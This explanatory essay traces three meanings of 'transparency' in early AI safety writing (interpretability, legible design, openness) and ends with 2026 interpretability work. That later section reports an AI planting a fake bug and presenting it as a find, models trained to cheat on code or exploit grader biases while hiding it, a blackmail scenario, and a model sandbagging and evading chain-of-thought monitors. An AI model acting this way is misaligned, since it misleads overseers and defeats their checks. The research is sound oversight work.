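# What "transparency" meant in early writing on AI safety and AI strategy

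## What are the three things that "transparency" could mean?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), transparency broadly means people's ability to see and understand an AI system, or the work of those who build it. *ABOUT ML* (2019), a guide to documenting machine-learning systems, reports that 47 of the 50 statements of AI principles in one collection mention transparency. Yet Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, still see little consensus on what it means, for whom and in what contexts. Their own broad definition covers the design, development and deployment of AI systems, so it includes the system itself, its design and the company that builds it.

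Between about 2008 and 2019, writers on the safety and strategy of advanced AI used "transparency" to mean at least three things: the ability to look inside a finished system, a design that its builders understand, and openness among developers, governments and the public.

### Trained networks and black boxes

Older AI programs follow rules that a person wrote. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an explainer from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a simplified autopilot that raises the plane's nose when it drops and rolls the plane back when it banks. Anyone who reads the rules knows what the program will do and why.

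A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic and contains no such rules. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple cut-off to the sums, and passes them to the next layer. Each later layer does the same with its own weights, until the last one gives an answer. Nobody chooses the weights. They start out as random values, and during training a program feeds the network one example after another, measures how far each answer is from the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The resulting trained model is a fixed arrangement of layers and a very long list of numbers.

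With two weights, the list would be easy to read. A unit that scores loan applicants by multiplying income by 0.8 and existing debt by −1.3, then adding the two, plainly counts debt against the applicant. In a large network millions or billions of weights feed into one another, and a single one rarely has a meaning of that sort. So a trained network tends to be a *black box*, a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs, even for those who hold a copy of every weight. (Luke Muehlhauser made the point in a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a non-profit in California: MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*.)

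*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011 draft, published 2014) illustrates the practical problem with a story about a bank that uses a learning program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The program never receives the applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When investigators submit ten equally qualified applications, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible, but if it is a decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions), an auditor may be able to discover that it uses addresses to mark down people who were born or used to live in poor neighbourhoods.

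### General AI and the fear of losing control

The writers who worried most about advanced AI were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with competence across many fields, including ones its makers never prepared it for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast this with Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could not play checkers. They also compare humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, whereas a human can learn to do both by watching them.

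The fear goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would become clever enough to improve themselves, then spot further improvements, and soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this the "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument and gives the purpose of their institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute) as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether general AIs would be able to improve themselves in this way. Their collected debate is over 700 pages long.

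A general AI would be hard to vouch for even without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with ordinary engineering. The designers of a nuclear reactor imagine specific failures, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and design the reactor so that none of them ends in disaster. Deep Blue's programmers already had to abandon that method. There were too many positions for them to list a good move for each, and a program that played only the moves they thought of would have played no better than they did. They gave up predicting its moves and were confident instead that whatever it played would tend to steer the game towards a win.

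A general AI would act in the world rather than on a chessboard, and nobody can write out its safe behaviour situation by situation. Its makers would have to specify what it should aim at, in terms of consequences, and then check that it does aim at that. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea whether his airplane will fly by flapping its wings or by filling itself with helium, but who assures everyone that it is very safe. They think this may be the only kind of assurance available for a general AI. It is hard to tell a well-founded assurance of this kind from wishful thinking, and the machine's good behaviour so far can't settle the question, since the worry concerns situations that have not yet come up. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, had treated overconfidence as the central problem, because people wrongly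 suppose that they already understand AI.

So a doubter wants evidence besides behaviour. "Transparency" refers to access to that evidence, which can come from more than one source.

### What is visible, to whom, and to learn what

A later paper, *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022), argues that transparency is always of some object, for some audience and for some purpose. Transparency exists when the audience can access information that is relevant, understandable and sufficient for that purpose. This account helps distinguish the things "transparency" could mean, because we can ask of any use of the word what is visible, to whom, and what the viewer hopes to learn.

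The audience for transparency matters. Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people and found that users, builders and policymakers wanted much the same things from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. But 53% of the builders thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of the users.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a neural network to run a country's electricity grid. Its engineers, a rival laboratory and the government all have questions about the network.

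*Transparency of internals* is the degree to which people can find out, by examining a trained model, what it computes and why it acts as it does. This requires access to the model's weights and the tools and skill to study them, which in practice usually limits it to the laboratory's own researchers. They want to know whether the model works for the reasons they suppose. At the imagined laboratory, an engineer traces a decision to cut power to one district back through the network and finds that it depended on the time stamps of the meter readings, not on the load. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) describes a similar real case, in which an image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies in tests, apparently by checking whether there was snow in the background.

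This kind of research is called *interpretability*, and it aims to do much more than help with debugging. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes a distant goal of building tools that would reveal a system's goals and its entire thought process. It also cautions that a system could be transparent in this sense and still say many false things. Inspecting a model may reveal behavior that people don't want.

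*Legibility of design* is the degree to which builders know, from how they constructed a system, why it should work and what its parts do. It concerns the plan and the reasons behind it, and it mainly serves the builders, who want confidence in the system before they switch it on. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts machine learning with bridges, planes and rockets, which engineers make highly reliable partly because they understand the physical principles involved and design each part to suit them. In machine learning, people's ability to create a system that performs a task often far exceeds their understanding of how the system does it. The imagined laboratory would have a legible design if its engineers could point to one component that forecasts demand and another that blocks any command liable to overload a line, and could explain from known principles why the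 two together keep the lights on. As things stand, they know every line of their training recipe, but they cannot tell from it which part of the resulting network does what.

This kind of transparency is easy to confuse with transparency of internals, because in both cases someone ends up understanding the machine. But with transparency of internals, people build the machine and then study it, much as biologists study an animal, whereas here they understand it because of how they built it.

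*Openness of development* is the release of information about an AI project to outsiders. In Bostrom's taxonomy, the information may be code, science or data, or may concern safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and a project can be more or less open about each. The viewers are now rivals, governments and the public, and much of what they hope to learn is about the people running the project, such as how far along they are, what their leaders intend and whether they are being careful. The imagined laboratory is open in this sense when it publishes its training code and its safety tests, so that the government can judge the precautions and the rival can judge how far behind it is, though some may not want the rival to know this. One part of openness is *disclosure*, the statements a developer publishes, voluntarily or because a law requires it, about its models, capabilities and safety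 practices.

Hayes and colleagues give a reason to keep openness somewhat separate from the other two senses. The causes of opacity they distinguish include secrecy, an audience's lack of technical skill, and the complexity of machine-learning systems, which even experts may not understand. A laboratory can choose to end secrecy, but it cannot come to understand its own network just by choosing to. Hayes and colleagues also object to equating openness with transparency, because openness is an attitude that shows in intentional acts, while transparency is a state of affairs. For example, a developer may be open and publish a great deal that helps nobody.

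Two further uses of "transparency" fall outside this comparison. One is an explanation for a person affected by a decision, such as an applicant refused credit or a defendant facing a sentence, who needs to understand that decision well enough to challenge it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes after-the-fact explanations from transparency proper, which concerns how the model works, though he allows that the line is not absolute. Writers on safety disagree about how useful such explanations are for their purposes. *Transparency and AGI safety*, a forum post from about 2021, holds that they help people to trust and adopt AI systems but do little for safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that explanations improve people's predictions, and that requiring a system to be explicable might rule out some of its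 stranger behaviour. An explanation can also satisfy people while telling them nothing. Weller recalls a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier: 60% succeeded with no reason given, and 93% succeeded when they said that they had to make copies. The other use comes from game theory, where programs are transparent to each other if each can read the other's source code before it acts. A program might then, for instance, cooperate only with a program whose code shows that it will cooperate in return.

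### Who the early writers were

Four groups matter most, and each leaned towards one sense without keeping strictly to it.

Judging from a few texts, MIRI leaned towards legibility of design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early work by Yudkowsky for the institute, describes the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. Muehlhauser's post fits this reading less neatly because it uses "transparent" both for systems that people can inspect and for methods that are clear by construction.

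The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its main contribution to the third sense is Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in which he asks whether releasing more would make the arrival of very powerful AI go better or worse. He uses the word "openness" there, but in the chapter with Yudkowsky he had called for algorithms that are "transparent to inspection", which concerns the machine. He mostly used a separate word for each of these two senses, which counts a little against the idea that everyone was confused.

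Advocates of open-source AI wanted developers to share their code and findings, so the openness they wanted was in development. Bostrom's example of this attitude is OpenAI, which had just been announced and had "open" in its name.

Finally, machine-learning researchers mostly meant transparency of a system's internals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) ask, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" They list this question with privacy, fairness and security as related topics, not among their five research problems. They also place MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community" and describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own, so the groups knew of one another but did not fully share a vocabulary.

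A word with several meanings can be harmless, but the suspicion about early writing on AI is that people confused the meanings of "transparency" and so misjudged which safety work to do first. Someone might have counted published code as progress towards knowing what a model will do, or neglected the study of trained models because a well-understood design seemed to make it unnecessary. Establishing this would take more than an occasional ambiguous sentence. It would take a text that bases a conclusion about one kind of transparency on evidence about another, and a choice about research or publication that followed from the mistake. Did that happen between 2008 and 2019, and if so, how often?

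## What does it take to see inside a trained model?

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, a rejected applicant sues a bank for racial discrimination. To settle the dispute, an auditor has to find out what the bank's lending program relies on in place of race. It isn't obvious why this should be easier with a decision tree than with a neural network, since she can run either program as often as she likes.

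Suppose the tree has a dozen questions, and the auditor follows one rejected application down from the top. The applicant's income is high enough and his debts are low enough, but the next question is whether he has ever lived in one of a list of districts. He has, and that branch ends in a rejection. When she changes only the old address and runs the application again, the program approves the loan. She now knows that the old address decided this case. She also knows which other applicants the question would exclude, because she can see every path that leads to it.

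With a neural network she can run the same experiment, and the decision may well flip again, but she learns about only one applicant. The address goes into the first layer along with everything else, and each later layer mixes it further with income, age and employment history, so she can't look in any single place to see when an old address counts against someone. She could try thousands more applications and still be guessing about the rest. To do better, she has to make sense of the numbers inside the network.

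### From numbers to a claim about behaviour

An inspector can read two kinds of numbers in a network. The weights stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results the layers compute from a particular input, so they differ from one loan application to the next. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out all these numbers, but they have no labels to show what they represent.

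The inspector therefore has to connect the numbers to human concepts. One way is to see which inputs make a given unit respond most strongly. *Transparency Trichotomy*, a forum post from about 2021, gives an example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Researchers judged 28 of the 64 features in its first layer to be Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle. Another way is to train a probe, a small separate program that predicts a chosen concept from the activations.

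A newer method, the Jacobian lens, labels activations with words from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Call the activation at layer $\ell$ for the token in position $t$ of a text $h_{\ell,t}$. If an experimenter nudges it slightly, the activations at the last layer shift too, both for that token and for every later one. The table of how much each final number moves when each earlier number moves is called a Jacobian. On a single text, the table mixes up what the activation generally disposes the model to output with the use that this text happens to make of it. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues average the table over positions and over a thousand texts:

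$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

They then multiply any activation they want to read by $J_\ell$, rescale the result, and apply the model's final step, which turns its last activation into a score for every word. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

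For instance, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, "nine" at later ones and "seven" later still. The model's output contained only the sentence about the painting.

A list of plausible words could still be a coincidence, so the next step is to change the activation and see what happens. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They measured how far the activation pointed in the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model answered "Rugby". Swaps across fourteen categories, such as languages, countries and animals, reliably pushed the implanted word up the list of likely answers. This supports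 the claim that what the lens displays at that point helps to determine what the model will report.

Inspection can go wrong at any of these steps. The inspector may be reading the wrong numbers, or too few of them. The part of an activation that a handful of lens words can account for is never more than 10% of its variance. A plain-language summary by Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts, does not involve this part. But the part strongly affects what the model reports. When Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap using only the portion of a concept that lies inside it, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the much larger portion outside. An inspector studying fluent, automatic behaviour may still find nothing to read. The lens also returns mostly noise in roughly the first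 third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether this reflects the model or a flaw in the method.

The labels can also be wrong. A probe may pick up information that a network contains but does not use. The bank's auditor might well be able to train a probe to predict race from the network's activations, because addresses carry information about race. That could work even if the network's decisions hardly depended on address, so the result would be suspicious but wouldn't answer the applicant's complaint. The lens avoids some of this trouble because it starts from what an activation causes, but it can only produce single tokens. The concept of a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the inspector has to notice that they belong together. Some lists make no sense to anybody, and even a list with "spider", "legs"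 and "eight" in it doesn't show how the model combines those concepts.

Finally, an inspector examines a model on some inputs and makes a claim about others. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, with the model's answer forced to begin with "I", the list contained many words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were essentially absent in a comparison model. No such signal appeared on requests unrelated to code, so an auditor who had tried only conversation would have passed the model.

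Even a successful inspection may establish less than people want. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that inspecting the design of a general AI's mind might verify that it was searching for solutions people would call ethical, but they did not think anyone could predict which solution it would find. They listed predictability as a separate requirement, comparing it to judges following precedent so that people can write contracts knowing how courts will read them.

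### Reading a system and asking it

If the bank's program could write English, the auditor might ask it why it turned the applicant down. Alignment writers use *active transparency* for cases like this, where the system reports on itself. In *passive transparency*, the system does nothing to shape what the inspector sees, as when an engineer reads a stored file of weights.

Some of these writers trust passive methods more because they have fewer ways to go wrong. A model's report on itself comes from the same machinery whose trustworthiness is in question. If that machinery has learned to please people, the report will tend to be pleasing, and if it has learned to pursue an aim its makers would object to, the report may leave this out. A misleading report is worse than none, because it reassures the inspector. However, passive methods are still much cruder.

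The boundary between the two isn't firm. Reading activations counts as passive only if nothing has shaped them in response to inspection, and training can shape them this way. Suppose a developer runs an inspection tool during training and penalises the network whenever the tool finds something bad. The network can reduce the penalty by losing the bad trait or by keeping it in a form the tool doesn't detect. On a strict view, transparency is reliably passive only if people could read that type of model however its training turned out.

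Instructions can change what an inspector sees inside a model, though the control is imperfect. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to think about the concept, but more often than when they gave no instruction. So for now, a model seems bad at keeping a concept out of view.

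They also trained a model using only its written answers. They interrupted ten thousand partly finished tasks with a question, such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained the model to answer in line with a set of ethical principles. They then tested it without asking such questions. In one test, they gave it a record of a programming session in which the assistant had failed to find a bug and planted one, and asked for a progress summary. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Words like "ethical" and "honestly" now appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything, and when the researchers removed these from the activations, the score rose to 0.22.

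It is encouraging that the readings and the behaviour changed together. In a second test, where a role-play description told the model to deceive people, removing the words undid only part of the improvement. The result also means that ordinary training on text can change what the lens displays. If a developer trained a model until the alarming words stopped appearing, their absence would not by itself be evidence that the disposition behind them had gone.

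A further worry is that inspection might reveal warning signs for a while, then fail once a much more capable system can hide from the tools both its reasoning and its intention to hide it. The developers would have no sign that this had happened.

### Inspection, training and architecture

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked at MIRI, divided the ways of understanding a model into transparency via inspection (examine the trained model), via training (reward the model for being understandable while it learns) and via architecture (choose a type of model that is easier to understand). *Transparency Trichotomy* uses this division and evaluates each kind by whether it will work for larger models, how easily it could be gamed, and how good an understanding it gives.

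Inspection depends on people judging individual features, as with the 28 Gabor filters, so the labour grows with the network unless someone automates it. It can also be gamed about as easily as human judgement can. According to the post, how much inspection can reveal was a question for experiments.

Transparency via training scales better because a computer does the work. But the developer has to write down a measure of understandability that the training process can optimise. This measure will probably be simple, and the network will tend to satisfy it without becoming understandable in the way the developer meant. One attempt penalised networks when a small decision tree could not imitate them, and the post about it concludes that the networks became no easier to interpret.

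The bank's decision tree belongs under architecture, and whether developers should prefer models of this kind is a question about design. But a readable type of model can become unreadable with size, as when a decision tree grows from five variables to five million. Labels on the parts can also mislead. MuZero, a game-playing program, has a component called a value network, but nothing in its training guarantees that this component computes only the value of a position. The post's best example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution. Electronic circuits are about as readable as machines get, but this one did not work without a logic gate that was not connected to the rest, because it exploited some physical effect that nobody had planned for.

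The three approaches can help one another. Training can make networks easier to inspect, and an architecture with a separate planning component gives inspectors a smaller part to examine. But a commenter on the post objected that all this was beside the point, because nobody knows what "understanding a model" means, at least not well enough to optimise for it. Inspectors don't know what kind of understanding would rule out bad behaviour. They might identify every filter in a network without noticing that the filters together search for ways to reach a goal. Developers who train for understandability don't know which measure to use, and those who choose an architecture don't know which of its features matter.

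The post's side conceded most of this, including that the division made roughly no progress on the hard part, but maintained that the method a developer plans to use affects which kind of understanding to look for. That claim seems right but limited. The loan auditor can manage without a general definition because she has a particular question about a particular rejection. The need for one becomes pressing when the question is whether a system might do anything terrible in any situation.

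### Understanding every part

Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, wanted inspection to answer that larger question. He called for mechanistic transparency, which means understanding how each part of a network contributes to its outputs, much as an engineer understands a machine. He expects powerful AI to consist of something like today's large neural networks, and training to give too little assurance about how they will behave in use. Developers can simulate some situations, but far from everything that an AI running Amazon might face, and the system's own actions will create new situations.

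Some inputs cannot occur in training. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose prime factors nobody knows, so a system could in principle behave well until it receives those factors and badly from then on. Filan therefore wants developers to be able to determine, before releasing a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He assumes that developers would not knowingly release such a system, since catastrophes are bad for them too.

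Filan sets two conditions for the examination. It must use methods people already have reason to trust, which rules out handing it to another machine-learning system that nobody has examined. The inspectors also need a theory of what a goal or a belief looks like in a network, in terms of structure they can check before switching the network on. Filan accepts that nobody has good definitions of this kind yet, and that inspectors may be unable to extract the information they need from an ordinary network in a reasonable amount of time.

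A critic of the plan had a long training in computer science and still did not understand a laptop at this level, even though people design laptops to be understandable, humanity as a whole understands them, and good teaching material exists. A trained network has none of these advantages. Filan answered that only a system's own developers needed to understand it, and that as far as he knew this was possible for laptops. The critic would have been shocked to find anyone who could follow how a laptop loads a website down to the individual gates, and surprised to find anyone who could do it for a laptop starting up.

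The comparison may be weaker than it seems. No single person completely understands a laptop, but laptops mostly work because different people understand different layers and rely on one another. A team might divide up a neural network in the same way, if the network can be separated into parts. Filan was working on this, and *Transparency Trichotomy* cites research by him and others as a hint that the effort of inspecting a network might grow more slowly than people feared.

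The critic's argument about cost is harder to answer. Chris Olah and his colleagues had spent years on a single image classifier, so human effort already made up more than 99% of the cost of a network that people understood. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to the size of the network, a system that people understood would still cost about a hundred times as much as a black box, and a company in a hurry would not pay that. Image classifiers are also a relatively easy case, because people already have concepts for what is in a picture and may have none for what a superhuman system computes. Even full understanding would not guarantee that a system works as intended, since programmers understand the code they write and it still has bugs. Filan replied that nobody knew how hard the job was, because so few people had tried.

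### Inspection in 2026

By 2026 researchers were inspecting language models far larger than that classifier, though with tools that aim at much less than mechanistic understanding. Gurnee and colleagues used their lens on records from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one record, the model had failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, and it inserted a fake one to present as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model wrote "add", before the model's text mentioned deception.

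They also tried the lens on a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that graded its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of the model's answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?", the lens listed "reward" and "bias". It listed neither word for a comparison model. An older version of the technique, which skips the averaged table, found neither word. This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew the hidden objective and looked for the two words that name it. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them among "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and might not have singled them out.

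In another of their experiments, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. But the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario, and in 71% of runs the model's written reasoning stated that this was a test. When the researchers removed that family of words from the activations, the share fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour depended only partly on treating the scenario as a test. Nobody could have learned how much from the model's behaviour in the original 180 runs.

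Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would reveal all scheming, and they note that it might miss a sufficiently practised bad habit. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, but outsiders cannot do the same for Claude without access to its internals.

Developers also rely on a more easily obtained source of evidence, the *chain of thought*, which is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is active transparency, since the model produces the text that the monitor reads. According to Gizmodo, Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers signed a paper in mid-2025 that called this evidence valuable but "fragile".

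OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that this evidence has become weaker. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor had and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and says this suggests the danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

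These results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Astra may misbehave less while also being harder for both insiders and outsiders to check. The evidence that it misbehaves less comes partly from monitoring, so the loss of visibility weakens that evidence somewhat. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought, and reading activations is the obvious candidate.

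The next models may be harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, so the model can do more of its computation without writing any text. They were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", other companies might, and urged him to lead the industry towards a common standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

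## What is a design that its builders understand?

Researchers who inspect a trained network are trying to understand what its builders never did. In most engineering, people understand a design before they build it, and some wanted the same in AI. In 2000, the AI researchers Fox and Das urged designers to ask whether their systems "work for good reasons" as well as whether they work.

Luke Muehlhauser quoted them in his 2013 MIRI post on transparency in safety-critical systems, where he set out a view he thought was common, partly to raise doubts about it. On this view, a system that people can see into allows checks that testing a black box does not, but the most capable AI methods tend to be the least transparent. It also holds that developers should put reliability ahead of capability where a malfunction can kill someone and the decision can't be reversed.

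### Learned, evolved and written systems

Muehlhauser compared the transparency of three families of methods. Machine learning did badly, mainly because of neural networks, though some of its methods are easier to understand. One is the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached to each variable. But a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a neural network.

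Evolutionary algorithms did no better. Such an algorithm generates many candidate solutions, favours the ones that score best, mutates and recombines them, and repeats. The programmer chooses how to score the candidates but not how they reach a high score. The resulting programs are often very long, with useless parts attached to a working core that can be almost impossible to pick out by hand.

Logic-based systems were judged the most transparent. Their builders write down what the system knows and how it may reason as statements with exact meanings. A medical program might contain the statements that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that nobody allergic to penicillins should receive one. A reader can check such statements for contradictions and work out what follows from them before anyone has written a program to run them. Engineers can sometimes also use formal verification, a mathematical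 proof that a system meets a written specification, as they have for flight controls, pacemakers and operating system kernels.

A formal proof that a design meets its specification covers only what the specification mentions, so it can miss problems that the specification's author did not foresee. It also assumes that the system's surroundings behave as expected, but hardware develops faults and users make mistakes. Formal methods take so much effort that even in one well-known success, engineers applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

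Muehlhauser concluded that people who want safe AI could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. These are two research programmes that would employ different people. The first aims at legibility of design. Its researchers choose or invent a method before there is a system to examine, and they succeed if the builders can explain in advance why the system should work. The second aims at transparency of internals. Its researchers take an opaque method as given and study the systems it produces. Muehlhauser's example was research on extracting rules from neural networks, in terms that people use, so that safety engineers could analyse them. He described these techniques as still fairly primitive.

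Muehlhauser had three doubts about the common view, and they bear mostly on the first programme. First, a logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure that this holds for 100,000 of each. A user can at least ask the Bayesian network for the probability of a claim, which may not be possible with the rules. Second, both kinds of system can express the same probabilistic model of the world, so the label may be a poor guide to how transparent a system is. Third, he asked how much transparency depends on the system itself and how much on its user interface. He mentioned the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner partly because its missile system had an unclear display. If size and presentation matter this much, choosing logic over neural networks does not by itself give a developer a design that anyone understands.

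### Working without probability theory

MIRI's own research went beyond choosing among existing methods. Nate Soares, who led the institute, explained why in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), using an example that, like Adrian Thompson's circuit, came from artificial evolution. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits had none of the capacitors that human designers rely on. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

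Suppose Bird and Layzell had wanted a circuit that worked anywhere, and had tested it in a simulation containing everything they thought relevant. The simulation would have left out radio waves, so the tests would never have shown that the circuit depended on them. Soares agreed that anyone building a machine smarter than humans must test it extensively, but he thought they would also need to know how it searches for solutions and why that search should find only satisfactory ones.

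To explain what sort of knowledge he meant, Soares imagined neural-network researchers with no formal understanding of probability. They would probably have got quite far and improvised half-formed substitutes for many of its ideas. But they would lack, for instance, the notion of a prior, the probability that a system gives to a hypothesis before it sees any evidence. Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior by a measure of how well it predicted the evidence, so a system that gives a hypothesis a prior of zero can never learn that it is true. An engineer who knows this can check for zero priors while designing the system, but one who doesn't may never find out why it fails to learn. Soares believed that AI theory was still missing several pieces as large as probability theory.

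To find the missing pieces, he asked what people still couldn't do if the task were much easier. For example, a computer the size of Jupiter might have one simple aim, to make as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, programmers already know how to write a program that maximises a score it receives from outside, provided the machine can't tamper with whatever produces the score. The program treats every possible short program as a guess about how the world works, discards those that don't match its observations, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions that the remaining guesses predict will lead to the highest score. It never looks inside the guesses, because it only needs the number that comes out.

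Diamond is a harder goal because the machine receives no score for it. The machine has to find the carbon atoms bound to four others in its own picture of the future. It also has to keep finding them after it discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for a computer of unlimited size.

In this example, the machine itself inspects its model of the world. In a footnote, Soares connected the problem with reasoning that programmers could inspect. He also described MIRI's aim as providing the tools to "inspect and analyze" smarter-than-human search processes before anyone deploys them. The tools he had in mind were concepts, such as that of a prior, which researchers were to have before any such system existed, though "inspect and analyze" sounds like transparency of internals.

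He also did not expect anyone to run the resulting algorithms. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end. Decades later, Deep Blue could not do this, but its builders relied on the ideas of a tree of moves and a search through it.

Jacob Cannell, who came from machine learning, objected in the comments. He compared the field to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation, the trade-offs are too complicated for formal analysis, and people find the better technique by experiment. He argued that developers could demonstrate safety the same way, by checking that a population of childlike AIs stayed benevolent as it grew larger and smarter. Soares replied that he did not expect exact solutions either. But he said the builders of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules and many special cases,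 could also have called their subject too messy for theory. Judea Pearl and others then worked out the mathematics of probabilistic networks, which made a whole class of improvised solutions obsolete.

Cannell answered that those networks had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were replacing them almost everywhere. Neural networks are more complex than the hand-made systems, but training generates the complexity, so the code people write is far simpler. Soares had asked whether a programmer from the future would explain the algorithm an AI uses to model the world, or say that it was just a big neural net that had trained for a long time. The developers of 2026, who use tools such as the Jacobian lens to find out what their own models represent, would have to give the second answer. Cannell better predicted how people would build powerful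 AI, but that doesn't resolve Soares's worry about what happens if they build it that way.

### Understandability and effability

People around MIRI also stated their outlook as a general principle, which they called the *understandability principle*. It holds that the better people understand what is going on inside their AI, the more likely they are to align it, that is, to get it to pursue the aims they intend. Its proponents admitted that in this broad form it might verge on an "applause light", a statement that wins approval without guiding anyone's decisions. They knew of no one who rejected it except people who also rejected the case for deliberate efforts to align AI. Because the principle supports passive inspection, explicitly written preferences and nearly anything else that lets people know what a part of the system does, it can't help a laboratory decide between Muehlhauser's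 two programmes.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Effability principle*, proposed something narrower and more controversial. He held that success becomes more likely with more insight into the deep structure of an AI's cognitive operations. His example was the idea of expected utility. An agent that follows it rates each action $a$ by adding up the value of the possible outcomes $o$, each weighted by its probability:

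$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to an outcome if it takes the action, and $U(o)$ is how much it values that outcome. Suppose a robot gives a value of 1 to having some cheese and 0 to not having it. It thinks that jumping will work with probability 0.8 and fetching a ladder with probability 0.5, so it jumps. The cheese turns out to be too high. The robot lowers its belief that jumping will work from 0.8 to 0.1 and goes for the ladder, but its goal stays the same.

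Someone who has never separated an AI's beliefs from its goals can easily conclude that an AI able to cope with a changing world must also be free to change its goals. Yudkowsky said that people had made this argument many times. He also pointed to a family of theorems showing that an agent whose choices don't defeat one another behaves as if it had some consistent probability function $P$ and utility function $U$. So a sufficiently capable AI will probably end up with something like a utility function even if nobody writes one, and the builders won't know where in the system it is. He thought it wiser to write one in deliberately.

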